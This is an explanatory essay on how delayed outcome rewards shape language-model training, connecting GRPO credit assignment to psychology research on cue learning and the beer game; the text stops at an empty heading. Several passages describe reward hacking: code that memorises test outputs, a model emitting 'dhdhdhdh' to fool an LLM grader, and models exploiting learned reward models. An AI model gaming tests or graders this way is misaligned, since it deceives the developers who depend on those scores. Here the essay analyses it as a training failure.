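# What models learn when trained on delayed outcome rewards in wicked environments

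## Delayed outcome rewards and wicked environments

An outcome reward is a score that a learner gets only for the final result of an attempt at a task. For example, an AI agent (a language model that can run commands and edit files) might work for a day on a software project. It reads code, tries several designs, drops most of them and submits a result, which a test program marks pass or fail. Training on that mark strengthens some of the agent's habits and weakens others. It isn't obvious which, because the agent made thousands of choices and the mark is a single bit.

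Some of the habits that training reinforces may be the ones the developer hoped for, such as reading the error message before changing the code. Others may have no effect on the result. If the agent happened to rename a few files during a run that passed, the renaming gets a share of the credit. The agent may also learn to pass without doing the work, such as by writing code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. People who learn from results face the same ambiguity. A manager who hires someone and looks at the sales figures a year later has a single number to judge a long series of decisions. Psychologists were studying what people learn from such numbers decades before anyone trained a language model this way.

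### How a mark changes a model

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that trains models by reward. A model's policy is its rule for choosing the next action, given what it has seen so far. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, and the horizon is the number of actions between the start and the reward. A verifier, which may be a program or a second model, scores the rollout. Language models write in tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token counts as an action.

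Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, reduces a whole family of methods to an update of roughly this shape:

change in weights ∝ A × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the policy's probability of taking action a in situation s. The term with ∇ is the direction to move the model's weights, its adjustable numbers, to make that action more likely. A is a score for how well things turned out. The update makes the action more likely when A is positive and less likely when A is negative. With an outcome reward, A comes from the result of the whole attempt, and the update doesn't measure what this particular action contributed to that result.

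The raw reward could serve as A, but the updates would then vary too much with the luck of a few samples. Most methods therefore subtract a baseline, a typical score for the task, from the reward. The result is the advantage, which measures how much better the attempt did than usual. Training then makes actions more likely if their attempt beat the baseline and less likely if it fell short, whatever the actions contributed. Lambert shows that subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the action makes the updates less variable without changing their average direction.

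Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, gets its baseline by comparing the model with itself. Shao and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced the method as a way to avoid training a second large model just to estimate the baseline, and *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) describes it as the "workhorse" for improving reasoning in language models. The model makes a group of attempts at the same task, the verifier marks each one, and each attempt gets the advantage

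A = (r − m) / s

where r is the attempt's own reward, m is the mean reward of the group and s is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token in the attempt then gets that same A.

Suppose the agent makes four attempts to repair a bug and one passes. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. The passing attempt gets 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failing attempt gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58.

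| Attempt | Reads the error log | Renames a variable | Repairs the faulty line | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | 1 | +1.73 |
| 2 | yes | no | no | 0 | −0.58 |
| 3 | no | yes | no | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4 | no | no | no | 0 | −0.58 |

Summing the advantages of the attempts that contain an action gives a rough estimate of how strongly training reinforces it. The sum is +1.73 for the repair and +1.15 each for reading the log and renaming the variable. Renaming the variable did nothing, yet in this one group it gets about two thirds as much reinforcement as the repair.

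The method can tell useful actions from useless ones only statistically, over a great many attempts. If renaming makes no difference to the result, it appears at the same rate in passing and failing attempts. The advantages in a group always add up to zero, so over many groups the pushes on renaming cancel on average. If reading the log helps the agent find the fault, it appears more often in passing attempts, and its pushes accumulate. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports training a reasoning model with GRPO on 16 attempts per question, 32 questions at a time, for 10,400 steps. Late in that run, a single attempt could be 65,536 tokens long, with the same advantage applied to every token.

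The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has criticized this tradeoff. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that an attempt may include several wrong approaches before it reaches the right answer, and that training then reinforces those approaches along with everything else. He called this "sucking supervision through a straw". A person who has solved a problem, by contrast, reviews the work and decides which parts went well.

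The obvious alternative is process feedback, or information or reward about the steps. Shao and colleagues tried a version of GRPO in which a second model scores each reasoning step, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onward. Karpathy says such schemes have not displaced outcome rewards partly for practical reasons. Comparing a final answer with the right one is trivial to automate, but there is no obvious way to grade a partial solution. If developers use another language model as the grader, the model in training can also learn to write steps that score well without being correct.

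When every attempt in a group gets the same reward, GRPO's advantages are all zero, and *RePO* (2025) notes that this happens most on tasks that are far too easy or far too hard. An agent that fails a day-long project on all four tries therefore learns nothing from four days of work. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which enlarges advantages in lopsided groups. If one attempt in eight passes, its advantage is +2.65, compared with +0.88 from subtracting the mean alone. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) puts the difference at nearly a factor of three for groups of that size. Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, object that this division weights questions unevenly, and that a further division by answer length introduces a length bias. Lambert sees a drawback in dropping the division by the standard deviation, since a lone success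 on a hard question may be just what the model should learn from. But that success may also be a fluke, which the division would amplify just as much.

### Kind and wicked environments

A learner draws the right lesson from repeated experience only if that experience resembles the situation in which the lesson will be used. The psychologist Robin Hogarth based a theory of intuition on this condition, and in 2001 he illustrated it with a story from the medical author Lewis Thomas. Early in the twentieth century, a physician in a New York hospital was known for spotting typhoid fever before anyone else could. He believed the tongue showed signs of the disease, so he felt each patient's tongue before making his forecast. His forecasts always came true because he was spreading typhoid with his hands.

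*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) distinguishes the learning setting, where a person gathers experience, from the target setting, where the person applies it. An environment is kind when the two match, apart from random error, and wicked when they differ systematically. The paper's running example is a personnel manager who selects job applicants with a test. The manager has seen how test scores related to performance among past applicants and must predict the performance of new ones.

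Two of the scheme's six cases are kind. In one, the match is perfect, so the score predicts performance exactly. In the other, the match is approximate because of chance, so high scorers perform better on average, but some do worse than expected and some low scorers do very well.

The remaining four are wicked. Part of the target may be missing from the experience, as when the firm has turned away everyone who scored below 10, so the manager has never seen how such people perform. The experience may also include cases that are missing from the target, as when the local university lowers its admission standards and the strongest candidates disappear from the pool, but the manager, unaware of this, goes on expecting them. In another case the two settings overlap only in part, because the firm gives the people it selects excellent mentors. Their good performance is partly due to the mentoring,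 so the manager's records make the test look more predictive than it is. Finally, the settings may have nothing in common, as when the manager judges applicants by physical appearance, which has no bearing on the job.

Random noise alone doesn't make an environment wicked, however much of it there is. Hogarth and colleagues accept that, with enough noise, a manager in a kind environment may predict worse than one in a wicked environment where only the low scorers' records are missing. Their scheme classifies environments by the cause of the mismatch, not by predictive accuracy. A changing environment can also be kind if the learner can infer the pattern of change from experience, as people do with the seasons. Learners can also make their own environment wicked, for example when a manager permanently avoids an option after one bad result.

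Popular usage is looser. David Epstein's bestseller *Range* (2019) describes feedback in wicked domains as "often delayed, inaccurate, or both". Hogarth's 2001 account was also broad, covering poor or missing feedback. The 2015 definition is more useful for thinking about training, because the remedies for delay and noise don't fix a systematic mismatch.

### Noise, delay and mismatch

A reward is noisy if, for example, the agent's test program crashes at random on one run in ten and reports a failure each time. A correct project then passes 90% of the time instead of always, while a broken one still never passes. Correct projects still score higher on average, and a larger number of attempts makes up for the smaller gap.

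Delay causes a different problem, called credit assignment. A reward can be accurate but arrive after thousands of actions, and the trainer still has to work out which of them caused the result. More attempts help here too, although the number required grows with the horizon. Process feedback, where the trainer can get it, addresses this problem directly.

With a systematic mismatch, the mark reliably measures something other than what the trainer wants. For example, the tests might use the same twenty inputs every time. Honest repairs pass 60% of the time, because the bug is hard, while code that simply stores the twenty expected outputs passes 95% of the time. Training would favour the stored outputs even if the marks were free of noise and arrived within a second, and further attempts would only strengthen that preference. Hogarth and colleagues warn that larger samples might not help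 where systematic factors are at work, as with the typhoid doctor, whose theory seemed to be confirmed by each new patient.

Two kinds of mismatch can make a training environment wicked in the 2015 sense. The score may differ from what the trainer wants, as with the twenty inputs. Or the score may be sound but the training tasks may differ from later ones, as when an agent trains on small, tidy projects and is then used on a large, disorganized old one.

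The three problems often occur together, and any of them can cause the same symptom. An agent that has picked up a useless habit may have had too few attempts for luck to average out, or it may have had plenty of attempts under tests that reward the habit. More training of the same kind would be a sensible response only in the first case.

### Competence, superstition and proxy exploitation

Working out what a model has learned requires measuring both the score it receives in training (the measured reward) and what the trainer wants, judged independently of that score (the intended outcome). The two can move in opposite directions. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about failed training runs, Verma (2026) mentions a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

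If we remove a single behaviour and leave everything else unchanged, the measured reward may or may not fall, and the intended outcome may or may not get worse. This gives four combinations.

| | Without it, the intended outcome gets worse | Without it, the intended outcome gets no worse |
|---|---|---|
| **Without it, the measured reward falls** | Competence (repairing the faulty line) | Proxy exploitation (storing the expected test outputs) |
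| **Without it, the measured reward does not fall** | Useful behaviour that earns no reward (writing code that colleagues can read) | Superstition (renaming a variable before each submission) |

A behaviour counts as competence only if it also keeps working when incidental features of the task change, such as the file names or the wording of the request. A behaviour counts as superstition only if training reinforced it, which excludes a harmless quirk that the model had from the start. Proxy exploitation, which many researchers call reward hacking, does not require an intention to cheat.

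In an interview, for example, Karpathy described a run in which one language model graded another's solutions to math problems. The reward suddenly jumped to nearly perfect, as if the student model had solved mathematics. But the solutions began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh", a string that the judging model happened to give full marks. Deleting the string should sharply lower the score without making the math any worse.

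Useful behaviour that earns no reward is easy to overlook because the score looks normal. But training doesn't reinforce this behaviour, and may gradually remove it if dropping it makes passing slightly easier.

This provisional scheme has weaknesses. Single attempts are too noisy to answer either question, so an investigator has to compare averages over many. Behaviours can also substitute for one another. If an agent runs the same check twice, removing either check changes nothing, so both look like superstition until the investigator removes them together. The second question is usually harder to answer because it needs a measure of success other than the reward, and a trainer who had a reliable measure that was easy to use would probably have used it as the reward.

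One model can have habits of all four kinds at once, so the labels don't sort models into types. DeepSeek-AI's project shows three of the four. The developers trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the first of its reasoning models, with rewards for correct final answers and for setting out the reasoning in a required format. Its accuracy on the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, which clearly counts as competence. Its reasoning was also hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. The developers wanted readable reasoning but hadn't rewarded it. When they later added a reward for keeping to one language, performance dropped slightly, so the mixing may have helped a little with the answers.

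The same developers refused to use learned reward models, networks trained to predict a score, for reasoning tasks because they had seen models exploit these reward models in large training runs. For general conversation, where they had no rule to check answers against, they did use learned rewards, but only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final stage, because they had found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy curve can't show whether it also picked up superstitions, because a habit that affects neither the reward nor the outcome doesn't change a plot of either. Finding such a habit requires removing it and running the model again.

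## People predicting from several unreliable cues

Psychologists have long used an experiment in which noise is almost the only obstacle to learning from results. A person sees a few cues, none of them fully reliable, predicts what will happen, and finds out a moment later. Each result follows a single prediction, so there is no need to trace it back through thousands of actions. People also can't score well without doing the task, because the score is the number of correct predictions.

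In multiple-cue probability learning, people learn to predict an outcome from several unreliable cues. *Multiple-Cue Probability Learning* (Little and Lewandowsky, 2012) distinguishes tasks whose cues take only a few values, such as red or green, from tasks whose cues vary continuously, such as the length of a bar. *Annotated Bibliography of Cue Probability Learning Studies* (Holzworth, 1999) lists 315 publications on such learning. Many of them are about whether seeing the outcomes is enough to make people better at predicting them.

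### Three hundred predictions

Castellan (1972), in *The Effect of Different Types of Feedback in Multiple-Cue Probability Learning*, tested 972 students at Indiana University. On each of 300 trials, a student saw a square or a triangle built from vertical or horizontal bars and had three seconds to predict whether a left or a right arrow would come next. The arrow then appeared for two seconds beside the figure and the student's prediction. The instructions warned that being right every time was virtually impossible, and that predictions had no effect on which arrow appeared.

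In one version of the task, the shape was useless, since each arrow was equally likely after a square or a triangle. But one direction of the bars preceded its usual arrow 83% of the time and the other did so 81% of the time, so a student who always followed the bars would have been right on about 82% of trials. In the other version, the shape carried some information too, but the best strategy was still to follow the bars, which would have been right on about 80% of trials.

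Students who saw only the outcomes improved. With the useless shape, they were right on 61% of the first hundred trials, 71% of the second hundred and 74% of the third. By then they followed the bars about 88% of the time, and the 12% of predictions that went against the bars explain nearly all of the gap between 74% and 82%. In the version where both cues carried information, they finished at 71% correct. They followed the bars about 91% of the time when the shape agreed, but only 74% when it disagreed.

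We can't tell from a score of 74% why students made mistakes. Some may never have worked out which cue mattered, while others may have known but sometimes gone against it on a hunch.

### Knowing the rule and applying it

The lens model, which grew out of the psychologist Egon Brunswik's work, separates errors caused by uninformative cues from errors caused by using cues badly. It treats the outcome and the person's judgment as depending on the same cues. *Implicit and Explicit Processes in Multiple Cue Judgement* (Rolison, 2009), a doctoral thesis, gives the example of a doctor making a diagnosis. Expertise won't help if the symptoms don't indicate the disease, but if they do, the result depends on how the doctor uses them.

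When judgments and outcomes are numbers, an investigator can fit two linear formulas, each a weighted sum of the cues. One formula predicts the outcome and the other predicts what the person will say. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, give the equation that connects them:

achievement = G × Re × Rs + C × √((1 − Re²)(1 − Rs²))

- Achievement is the correlation between the person's judgments and the outcomes.
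- Re is the predictability of the environment, or how closely the outcomes follow the best linear formula.
- Rs is the person's consistency, or how closely the judgments follow the person's own formula.
- G is the match between the two formulas, measured as the correlation between their predictions. It is 1 when the person gives the cues the right relative weights.
- C is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. It is above zero if, for example, the person makes good use of a clue that the investigator didn't record.

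Suppose people predict a number from the lengths of two bars on a screen, which vary independently. The left bar's length correlates 0.80 with the number, and the right bar's length is unrelated to it. Anna has worked this out and uses only the left bar, but her judgments vary even when that bar's length is the same, so her consistency is 0.71. Ben is perfectly consistent, but he gives both bars equal weight. Because the bars are independent, his G is 1/√2, which is also 0.71. C is zero for both people.

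| | G (knows the rule) | Re (predictability) | Rs (applies it) | Achievement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Ben | 0.71 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.57 |

Anna and Ben have the same score but need different help. Ben would improve if someone told him to ignore the right bar, which Anna already knows to do. If a computer applied Anna's own formula, her achievement would rise to 0.80. Doing the same for Ben would leave his at 0.57, because he already applies his formula consistently, but it is the wrong formula.

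In a 1972 paper, Kenneth Hammond and David Summers called the two components knowledge and cognitive control. As Holzworth summarises it, they argued that people often do badly because their control is incomplete, even when their knowledge is sound.

Karelaia and Hogarth's averages fit this view fairly well. They combined 259 task environments from 78 papers, with almost 320,000 judgments. Mean achievement was 0.55, and the means for G, Re and Rs were 0.81, 0.79 and 0.80. The median G was 0.91, so in a typical study people weighted the cues nearly correctly. If people had applied their own formulas with perfect consistency, mean achievement would have been about 0.64. The published version (2008) covers a slightly different set, 249 environments from 86 papers, and also finds fairly high achievement on average.

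These figures are averages of each study's average results, and they are affected by the flaws in the original studies. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) argues that earlier meta-analyses did not properly correct for measurement error, which may have distorted their estimates of how much studies differ and why.

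Experiments that varied noise on purpose suggest that it makes people's judgments worse. Holzworth describes one from 1973, by Terry Connolly and V. Miklausich, that used three levels of error in the outcomes people saw and found that more error hurt performance, mainly by weakening cognitive control. Across the 259 environments, however, Karelaia and Hogarth found almost no correlation between predictability and either G or Rs, which suggests that people learn and apply rules about as well in noisy tasks as in predictable ones. The experiments deserve more weight because those environments differed in many ways besides their noise.

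### Outcomes compared with other feedback

If people have trouble applying what they know, seeing noisy outcomes might hurt their performance more than it helps. Hammond, Summers and Deane tested this in a 1973 experiment with 30 undergraduates. Some saw the outcome after every trial, some received information about the task's properties, and some received both. Holzworth reports that outcome feedback was unnecessary for improvement and also impeded performance.

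This often-cited finding applies only to people who could have been given a description of the task instead. It doesn't show that seeing outcomes makes an untrained person predict worse than before. The sample was also small, with thirty students in three conditions. A larger experiment by Todd and Hammond in 1965, with 72 students, found no harm from outcomes. According to Holzworth's summary, students did better when they could compare how they used the cues with how useful the cues really were than when they saw only outcomes. Showing them the outcomes as well gave no further benefit.

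Researchers call such information cognitive feedback, and they don't all mean the same thing by it. Balzer, Doherty and O'Connor reviewed the subject in 1989. Balzer, Sulsky and colleagues (1992), in *Task information, cognitive information, or functional validity information*, summarise how that review divided cognitive feedback into three components:

- task information, such as how strongly each cue is related to the outcome
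- cognitive information, such as how heavily the person has been relying on each cue
- functional validity information, which describes how the person's judgments relate to the task, for example through the achievement score

The components were usually given together, so it was unclear which one produced any benefit. The 1992 experiment separated them and found that task information was the necessary component, as Balzer, Hammer and colleagues report in *Effects of cognitive feedback components, display format, and elaboration on performance*. An earlier study by Nystedt and Magnusson had found much the same. Twelve judges predicted students' achievement from five test results. They did substantially better when they knew how valid each test was, but learning how they themselves weighted the tests brought no further improvement.

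Task information works because it gives people much of the answer. Someone who is told that the right-hand bar is useless doesn't have to discover it. Task information also differs from the step-level rewards that some developers give models, since it describes the environment and doesn't grade the learner's reasoning. Its success leaves open how much people can learn from outcomes alone.

Karelaia and Hogarth compared achievement in the first and last blocks of trials in the studies where people had a chance to learn. The environments in these studies averaged 103 trials. Some combined more than one type of feedback, so they appear in more than one row.

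| Feedback | Environments | Achievement at the start | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Outcomes | 99 | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| The person's own weights | 25 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| Task information | 33 | 0.23 | 0.29 |

People in the outcome studies started from a higher level, which left them less room to improve. This may be why outcomes look worse than no feedback in the table. After allowing for starting level and features of the task, Karelaia and Hogarth found no evidence that either outcomes or information about one's own weights helped. Task information improved the product of G and Rs by roughly 0.1. In the corresponding analysis of achievement itself, no type of feedback had a statistically significant effect.

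People who saw outcomes improved by 0.15 on average. The outcomes may not have caused this, because people can also become steadier with practice. Only ten environments gave no feedback, which is too few to tell whether the outcomes were the cause.

Castellan's experiment tested a different claim, that people predict better when they get information beyond the outcomes. Every student saw the outcome of every trial. Most also received a message every 10 or 20 trials, which gave either their percentage of correct answers or information about how useful each cue was, how much they relied on each cue, or both. No type of message improved performance. Castellan concluded that every type except the percentage correct made it worse, but the damage was modest and mostly early. In the last hundred trials with the useless shape, the groups that received messages scored between 70% and 77%, compared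 with 74% for students who saw only outcomes. Accuracy did not differ systematically between the types of message.

### Why people drop a correct rule

The Swedish psychologist Berndt Brehmer explained these disappointing results in a 1980 paper called *In one word: Not from experience*. He argued that people use outcomes to test a small set of hypotheses they already have, rather than inferring rules from experience. If the right hypothesis isn't in that set, they won't find it by seeing more outcomes. If it is, they may still reject it because they expect a rule to work every time.

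Brehmer's earlier experiments support the part about the stock. In a 1974 paper, he proposed that people have a ranking of possible relations between a cue and an outcome, and try the strongest candidates first. He ran five experiments with 140 students in total. According to Holzworth, a straight line sloping upward (more of the cue, more of the outcome) came to mind more readily than one sloping downward, and a U-shaped curve came last. Students learned the higher-ranked relations faster. When Brehmer asked them what they were thinking, they reported testing hypotheses in the order of the ranking.

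The expectation that rules should be exact matters more for Castellan's students, whose task had a very simple rule. A rule that is correct 80% of the time has only a one in three chance of getting through five trials without an error. A person who drops any rule as soon as it fails will keep the correct one for five trials on average, get four of them right, and then abandon it because of a chance error. A worthless rule, right half the time, lasts two trials on average and gives her one correct answer. If she alternates between the correct rule and a worthless one, she will be right on five trials out of seven, or 71%. If she tries three worthless rules each time before coming back to the correct one, her score falls to 64%, even though she keeps finding the correct rule.

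In the lens model, this person would look like Anna. As long as her worthless rules don't all favour the same cue, their effects roughly cancel, so her average weights are about right but her consistency is poor.

People can avoid abandoning a good rule too soon by keeping a tally and ignoring single failures, but this takes more patience than it seems. If a person tries a rule that is right 80% of the time and another that is right 70% of the time on twenty trials each, the better rule will be ahead by two correct answers on average, but luck typically shifts that difference by nearly three. After 300 trials each, the expected lead is 30 and luck typically shifts it by about ten. Joshua Klayman, who studied how people test hypotheses, points out that when hypotheses are probabilistic, no single test is decisive and there is no logically required way to revise them. Dropping a rule after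 one failure is sensible if the rule is supposed to be exact, so it can look like good reasoning even when the rule is probabilistic and dropping it is a mistake.

Telling people that a task involves chance doesn't seem to help much. Brehmer and Kuylenstierna ran four experiments on instructions and found that people did not change their strategy when they learned that the task was probabilistic (*Task information and performance in probabilistic inference tasks*, 1978). They also gave the task a subject matter that participants themselves associated with chance, but participants' general approach stayed the same (*Content and consistency in probabilistic inference tasks*, 1980).

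An older experiment, by Peterson and Ulehla in 1965, was more successful. They suspected that people depart from the best prediction because they look for patterns in the sequence of events. They had 21 people generate the events by throwing a die, which made patterns implausible, and gave 21 others a prearranged sequence. Holzworth reports that the people who threw the die made the best prediction more often. Seeing the randomness produced may be more convincing than hearing about it, though the tasks were too different to compare directly.

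Outcome feedback has problems besides noise. Adelman (1981) compared it with cognitive feedback in tasks where the content gave no hint of how the cues worked. Cognitive feedback led to higher achievement even when the cues predicted the outcome perfectly. A correct rule never fails under those conditions, so noise can't explain why the outcome group did worse. Those people still had to find the rule, as Brehmer's argument about hypotheses would suggest.

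### What people do learn from outcomes

Brehmer's title overstates the case if it means that people learn nothing this way. In another 1965 experiment, Peterson, Hammond and Summers gave 57 people 200 trials with three cues, which were related to the outcome by a simple weighted sum. Holzworth reports that people's predictions correlated at about 0.73 with the outcomes, when the best possible correlation was 0.83. They gave the cues weights of about 0.41, 0.33 and 0.21, compared with ideal weights of 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17. After the first 40 trials, the weights were in the right order and clearly separated.

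The same researchers also showed 29 nurses three cues with weights of 2/3, 1/3 and zero, then reversed the order of the weights halfway through, after 100 trials. The nurses ranked the cues correctly within the first 20 trials, but after the change they didn't get the new order right until the third block of 20. So people can correct a rule from outcomes alone, though this takes longer than learning the original rule.

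These successes involved the kind of relation at the top of Brehmer's ranking. In Rolison's eight experiments, people learned positive cues (more of the cue means more of the outcome) without much sign of deliberate reasoning, but they needed it to learn negative cues. This may explain why the top-ranked relation is easy to learn. People seem able to learn from outcomes alone when the answer is close to what they would have guessed anyway.

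Cue direction may also explain why Castellan's messages were useless. They gave a number for each cue, such as 0.64 for the bars. Students could learn from the number that the bars mattered, but not whether vertical bars went with the left arrow or the right. In *The effectiveness of feedback in multiple-cue probability learning*, Newell and colleagues (2009) tried to explain why added feedback usually helps when cues are continuous and usually fails when they take only two values. In three experiments with two-valued cues, they found that added feedback could be effective if it helped people infer each cue's direction. People then appeared to add the cues up, even though the environment was nonlinear.

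This finding shows that cognitive feedback can help, despite Castellan's negative result. But it is also consistent with Brehmer, because participants used the new information to fill in a simple additive rule they already had.

### Where the errors fall

All these studies leave it unclear whether the amount of noise or its arrangement matters more. *The Role of Feedback Contingency in Perceptual Category Learning* (Ashby and Vucovich, 2016) changed the arrangement but kept the amount fixed, so the best possible strategy was right 80% of the time in every condition. Participants sorted 600 striped discs, which varied in the width and angle of their stripes, into categories A and B. A high tone meant correct and a low tone meant wrong.

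In the high-contingency condition, the unavoidable errors were mostly on borderline discs, so someone using the right rule could learn to expect them. The low-contingency condition used the same discs, but the researchers switched the labels of a random 20% of each category, which made errors just as likely on obvious discs as on borderline ones. Feedback contingency, in this sense, is how well a learner can eventually predict whether the feedback will be good or bad.

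For half the participants, thin stripes were A and thick stripes were B, a rule that is easy to put into words. The others had to combine width and angle in a way that is hard to describe. The first experiment had 80 participants. The second had 101 and left a gap between the categories, because people with imperfect eyesight might otherwise have had a slight advantage in the high-contingency condition. The table gives accuracy at the end of training; guessing would produce 50%.

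| | High contingency | Low contingency |
|---|---|---|
| Easily stated rule, first experiment | 73% | 57% |
| Combined rule, first experiment | 68% | 58% |
| Easily stated rule, second experiment | 72% | 57% |
| Combined rule, second experiment | 68% | 58% |

In the second experiment, 24 of the 54 people in the low-contingency conditions appeared to be guessing at the end, compared with 3 of the 47 in the high-contingency conditions. But 5 of the 30 people who had the easy rule and low contingency reached an average of 77%, close to the maximum.

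Ashby and Vucovich suggest an explanation for the easy rule that fits the account of rule-dropping above. A person who gets a disc with stripes of middling width wrong can blame a misjudged width and keep the rule. If the stripes are extremely thin and the tone still signals an error, the person can't plausibly blame misjudgment and concludes that the rule was wrong. They present this as a hypothesis, since their experiments didn't record when people changed rules. For the combined rule, they suspect instead that the brain's dopamine system responds more weakly to rewards it can't predict.

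They also note that standard reinforcement learning models do not predict this failure. These models learn more from surprising feedback, and the feedback favoured the correct answer on four out of five trials in both conditions, so low contingency should have improved learning or at least not harmed it.

Castellan's results don't fit this theory well. The students' errors were also unpredictable, because each combination of shape and bars had fixed odds, yet they reached 74%. Ashby and Vucovich suggest that people in earlier experiments of this type may have memorised the answers. Castellan's task had only four figures, which were shown repeatedly, whereas participants in the disc experiments never saw the same disc twice.

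### Competence that doesn't settle

In Hogarth's terms, the noise in these experiments is kind. The odds stay the same from trial to trial, apart from deliberate changes like the one the nurses faced, and people are tested on the same task they practise. Castellan's students also saw the outcome whatever they predicted, whereas a manager who avoids an option after one bad result gets no more evidence about it. A learner that kept averages would get closer to the best rule with more trials. The same applies to language models trained on how real events turned out, as long as the noise in those events is also random.

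Proxy exploitation is impossible here, because the measured reward and the intended outcome are both the number of correct predictions. Following the bars is competence, because people would make fewer correct predictions without it. The typical failure is dropping that rule after an unlucky trial. If people stopped doing this, they would make at least as many correct predictions, and probably more. That puts the habit in the same cell of the table as superstition, but a habit is a superstition only if training reinforced it, and these experiments don't show that outcomes reinforced the switching. The switching is better described as a sign of partly acquired competence.

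Relying on a useless cue is a better candidate for superstition, because it is rewarded by chance half the time. By the end, Castellan's students hardly used the useless shape on average, but some may have favoured squares and others triangles, which would cancel out in the average. In a separate experiment published in 1973, Castellan varied the number of irrelevant cues for 595 students over 400 trials. Holzworth reports that the irrelevant cues affected performance, and that the effect shrank with practice but never disappeared.

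## People managing supply chains and hiring staff

Castellan's students saw which arrow came up within seconds, whatever they had predicted. Managers rarely get feedback this quick or complete. A warehouse manager may wait weeks for stock to arrive, and will have placed several more orders by then. An employer finds out how the people she hired perform, but not how those she rejected would have. Both late and missing outcomes can leave people with false beliefs about their decisions.

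### The beer distribution game

The best-known experiment on late outcomes is the beer game, a board game MIT developed to teach management students. Four players run a supply chain as retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Each week, every player receives a delivery and fills as many orders as stock allows. They then decide how much to order from the next player up the chain, except for the factory player, who decides how much to brew. Beer takes three or four weeks to arrive, or longer if the supplier has run out.

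Keeping a case in stock costs $0.50 a week, and owing one to a customer costs $1.00. The team tries to minimise its total cost. Players can't talk to each other, and only the retailer sees how much customers buy.

*Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987), a working paper whose final version appeared in 1989, analysed eleven games played by 44 students and executives. Each player begins with 12 cases in stock. Customers buy four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight a week from then on.

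Players' orders still rose and fell sharply. The factory's orders peaked at an average of 32 cases a week, four times what customers were buying. Players typically ran up large backlogs around weeks 20 to 25 and had far too much beer a few weeks later. The average team's costs were $2,028. A computer that followed a simple ordering rule, with no more information than the players had, ran the chain for $204. Even the retailers, who could see that demand was steady, spent about eight times what the computer spent in their position.

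Sterman had records of 48 games but discarded all but eleven because of bookkeeping errors. The costliest games were slightly more likely to contain such errors, so the remaining games probably slightly overstate how well players did.

### Ordering the same beer twice

A simplified example shows where the swings come from. A shop's deliveries take three weeks, its target stock is 12 cases, and its sales have just doubled from four cases a week to eight. The last three orders, of four cases each, are still on their way. One manager orders eight cases a week to replace sales, plus enough to bring the stock back up to 12, and ignores beer already on order. Another does the same but also tracks the beer on order, aiming to have 16 cases on the way each time she places a new order.

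| Week | Stock, ignoring pending orders | New order | Stock, counting pending orders | New order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 8 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 12 | 8 |
| 5 | 12 | 8 | 12 | 8 |
| 6 | 24 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| 7 | 32 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| 8 | 32 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| 9 | 24 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| 10 | 16 | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| 11 | 8 | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| 12 | 0 | 20 | 12 | 8 |
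| 13 | −4 | 24 | 12 | 8 |

The shop will be only 12 cases short, because three deliveries will each be four cases too small. The manager who counts pending orders makes up the shortfall with one large order. The manager who ignores them tries to fill the same gap four weeks in a row and orders 32 extra cases. When these arrive, he stops ordering for four weeks, which causes a second shortage worse than the first, although his customers have bought exactly eight cases every week.

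In the full game, each player's swings become the next player's demand, so they grow along the chain. To find out how much attention players paid to pending orders, Sterman fitted a rule to each player's decisions:

order = expected sales + a × (target − stock − b × beer on order)

Here a is the fraction of the gap that the player tries to close each week, and b is the fraction of pending orders that the player takes into account. The best value for both was 1. The average b was 0.34, and only five of the 44 players had a b above two thirds. Sterman compares players who underweight pending orders to a restaurant customer who is still hungry and so orders another dinner whenever the waiter passes.

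The factory player on a team called Grizzly had a b of zero, meaning the player ignored pending orders. When the distributor's orders rose from 4 to 20 cases, the factory's rose from 4 to 50, and its stock later reached 69. On a team called Suds, the factory player counted pending orders in full. The Suds distributor's orders rose even more sharply, but the factory raised its own orders by less than the distributor had.

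The players' main problem was the rule they followed. When Sterman had a computer apply each player's own rule consistently every week, costs fell by only about 5%. The players were more like Ben, who consistently used the wrong formula, than Anna, who knew the right one but applied it unevenly.

### Why players blamed the customers

After each game, the organisers asked players to sketch what customers had been buying. Most drew a large rise followed by a collapse, with peaks of 12 to 40 cases a week. Some refused to believe the real figures. Few players suggested that their own decisions had caused the swings, and many said they could have done better with better forecasts.

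The manager in the table who ignores pending orders already forecasts sales perfectly from the first week, so a better forecast would not have solved the problem. Dogan and Sterman analysed games in which customers bought four cases every week and all the players knew this in advance. Orders still oscillated and grew along the chain, so noise in demand can't be the whole explanation.

Over-ordering is a mistake that delay makes hard to recognise. By the time the surplus arrives, the order that caused it is weeks old, while the player can see incoming orders falling now. Over-ordering isn't proxy exploitation, because the team's score is the same cost it is trying to reduce, and it isn't superstition, because it makes the score worse.

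### Practice with delays and side effects

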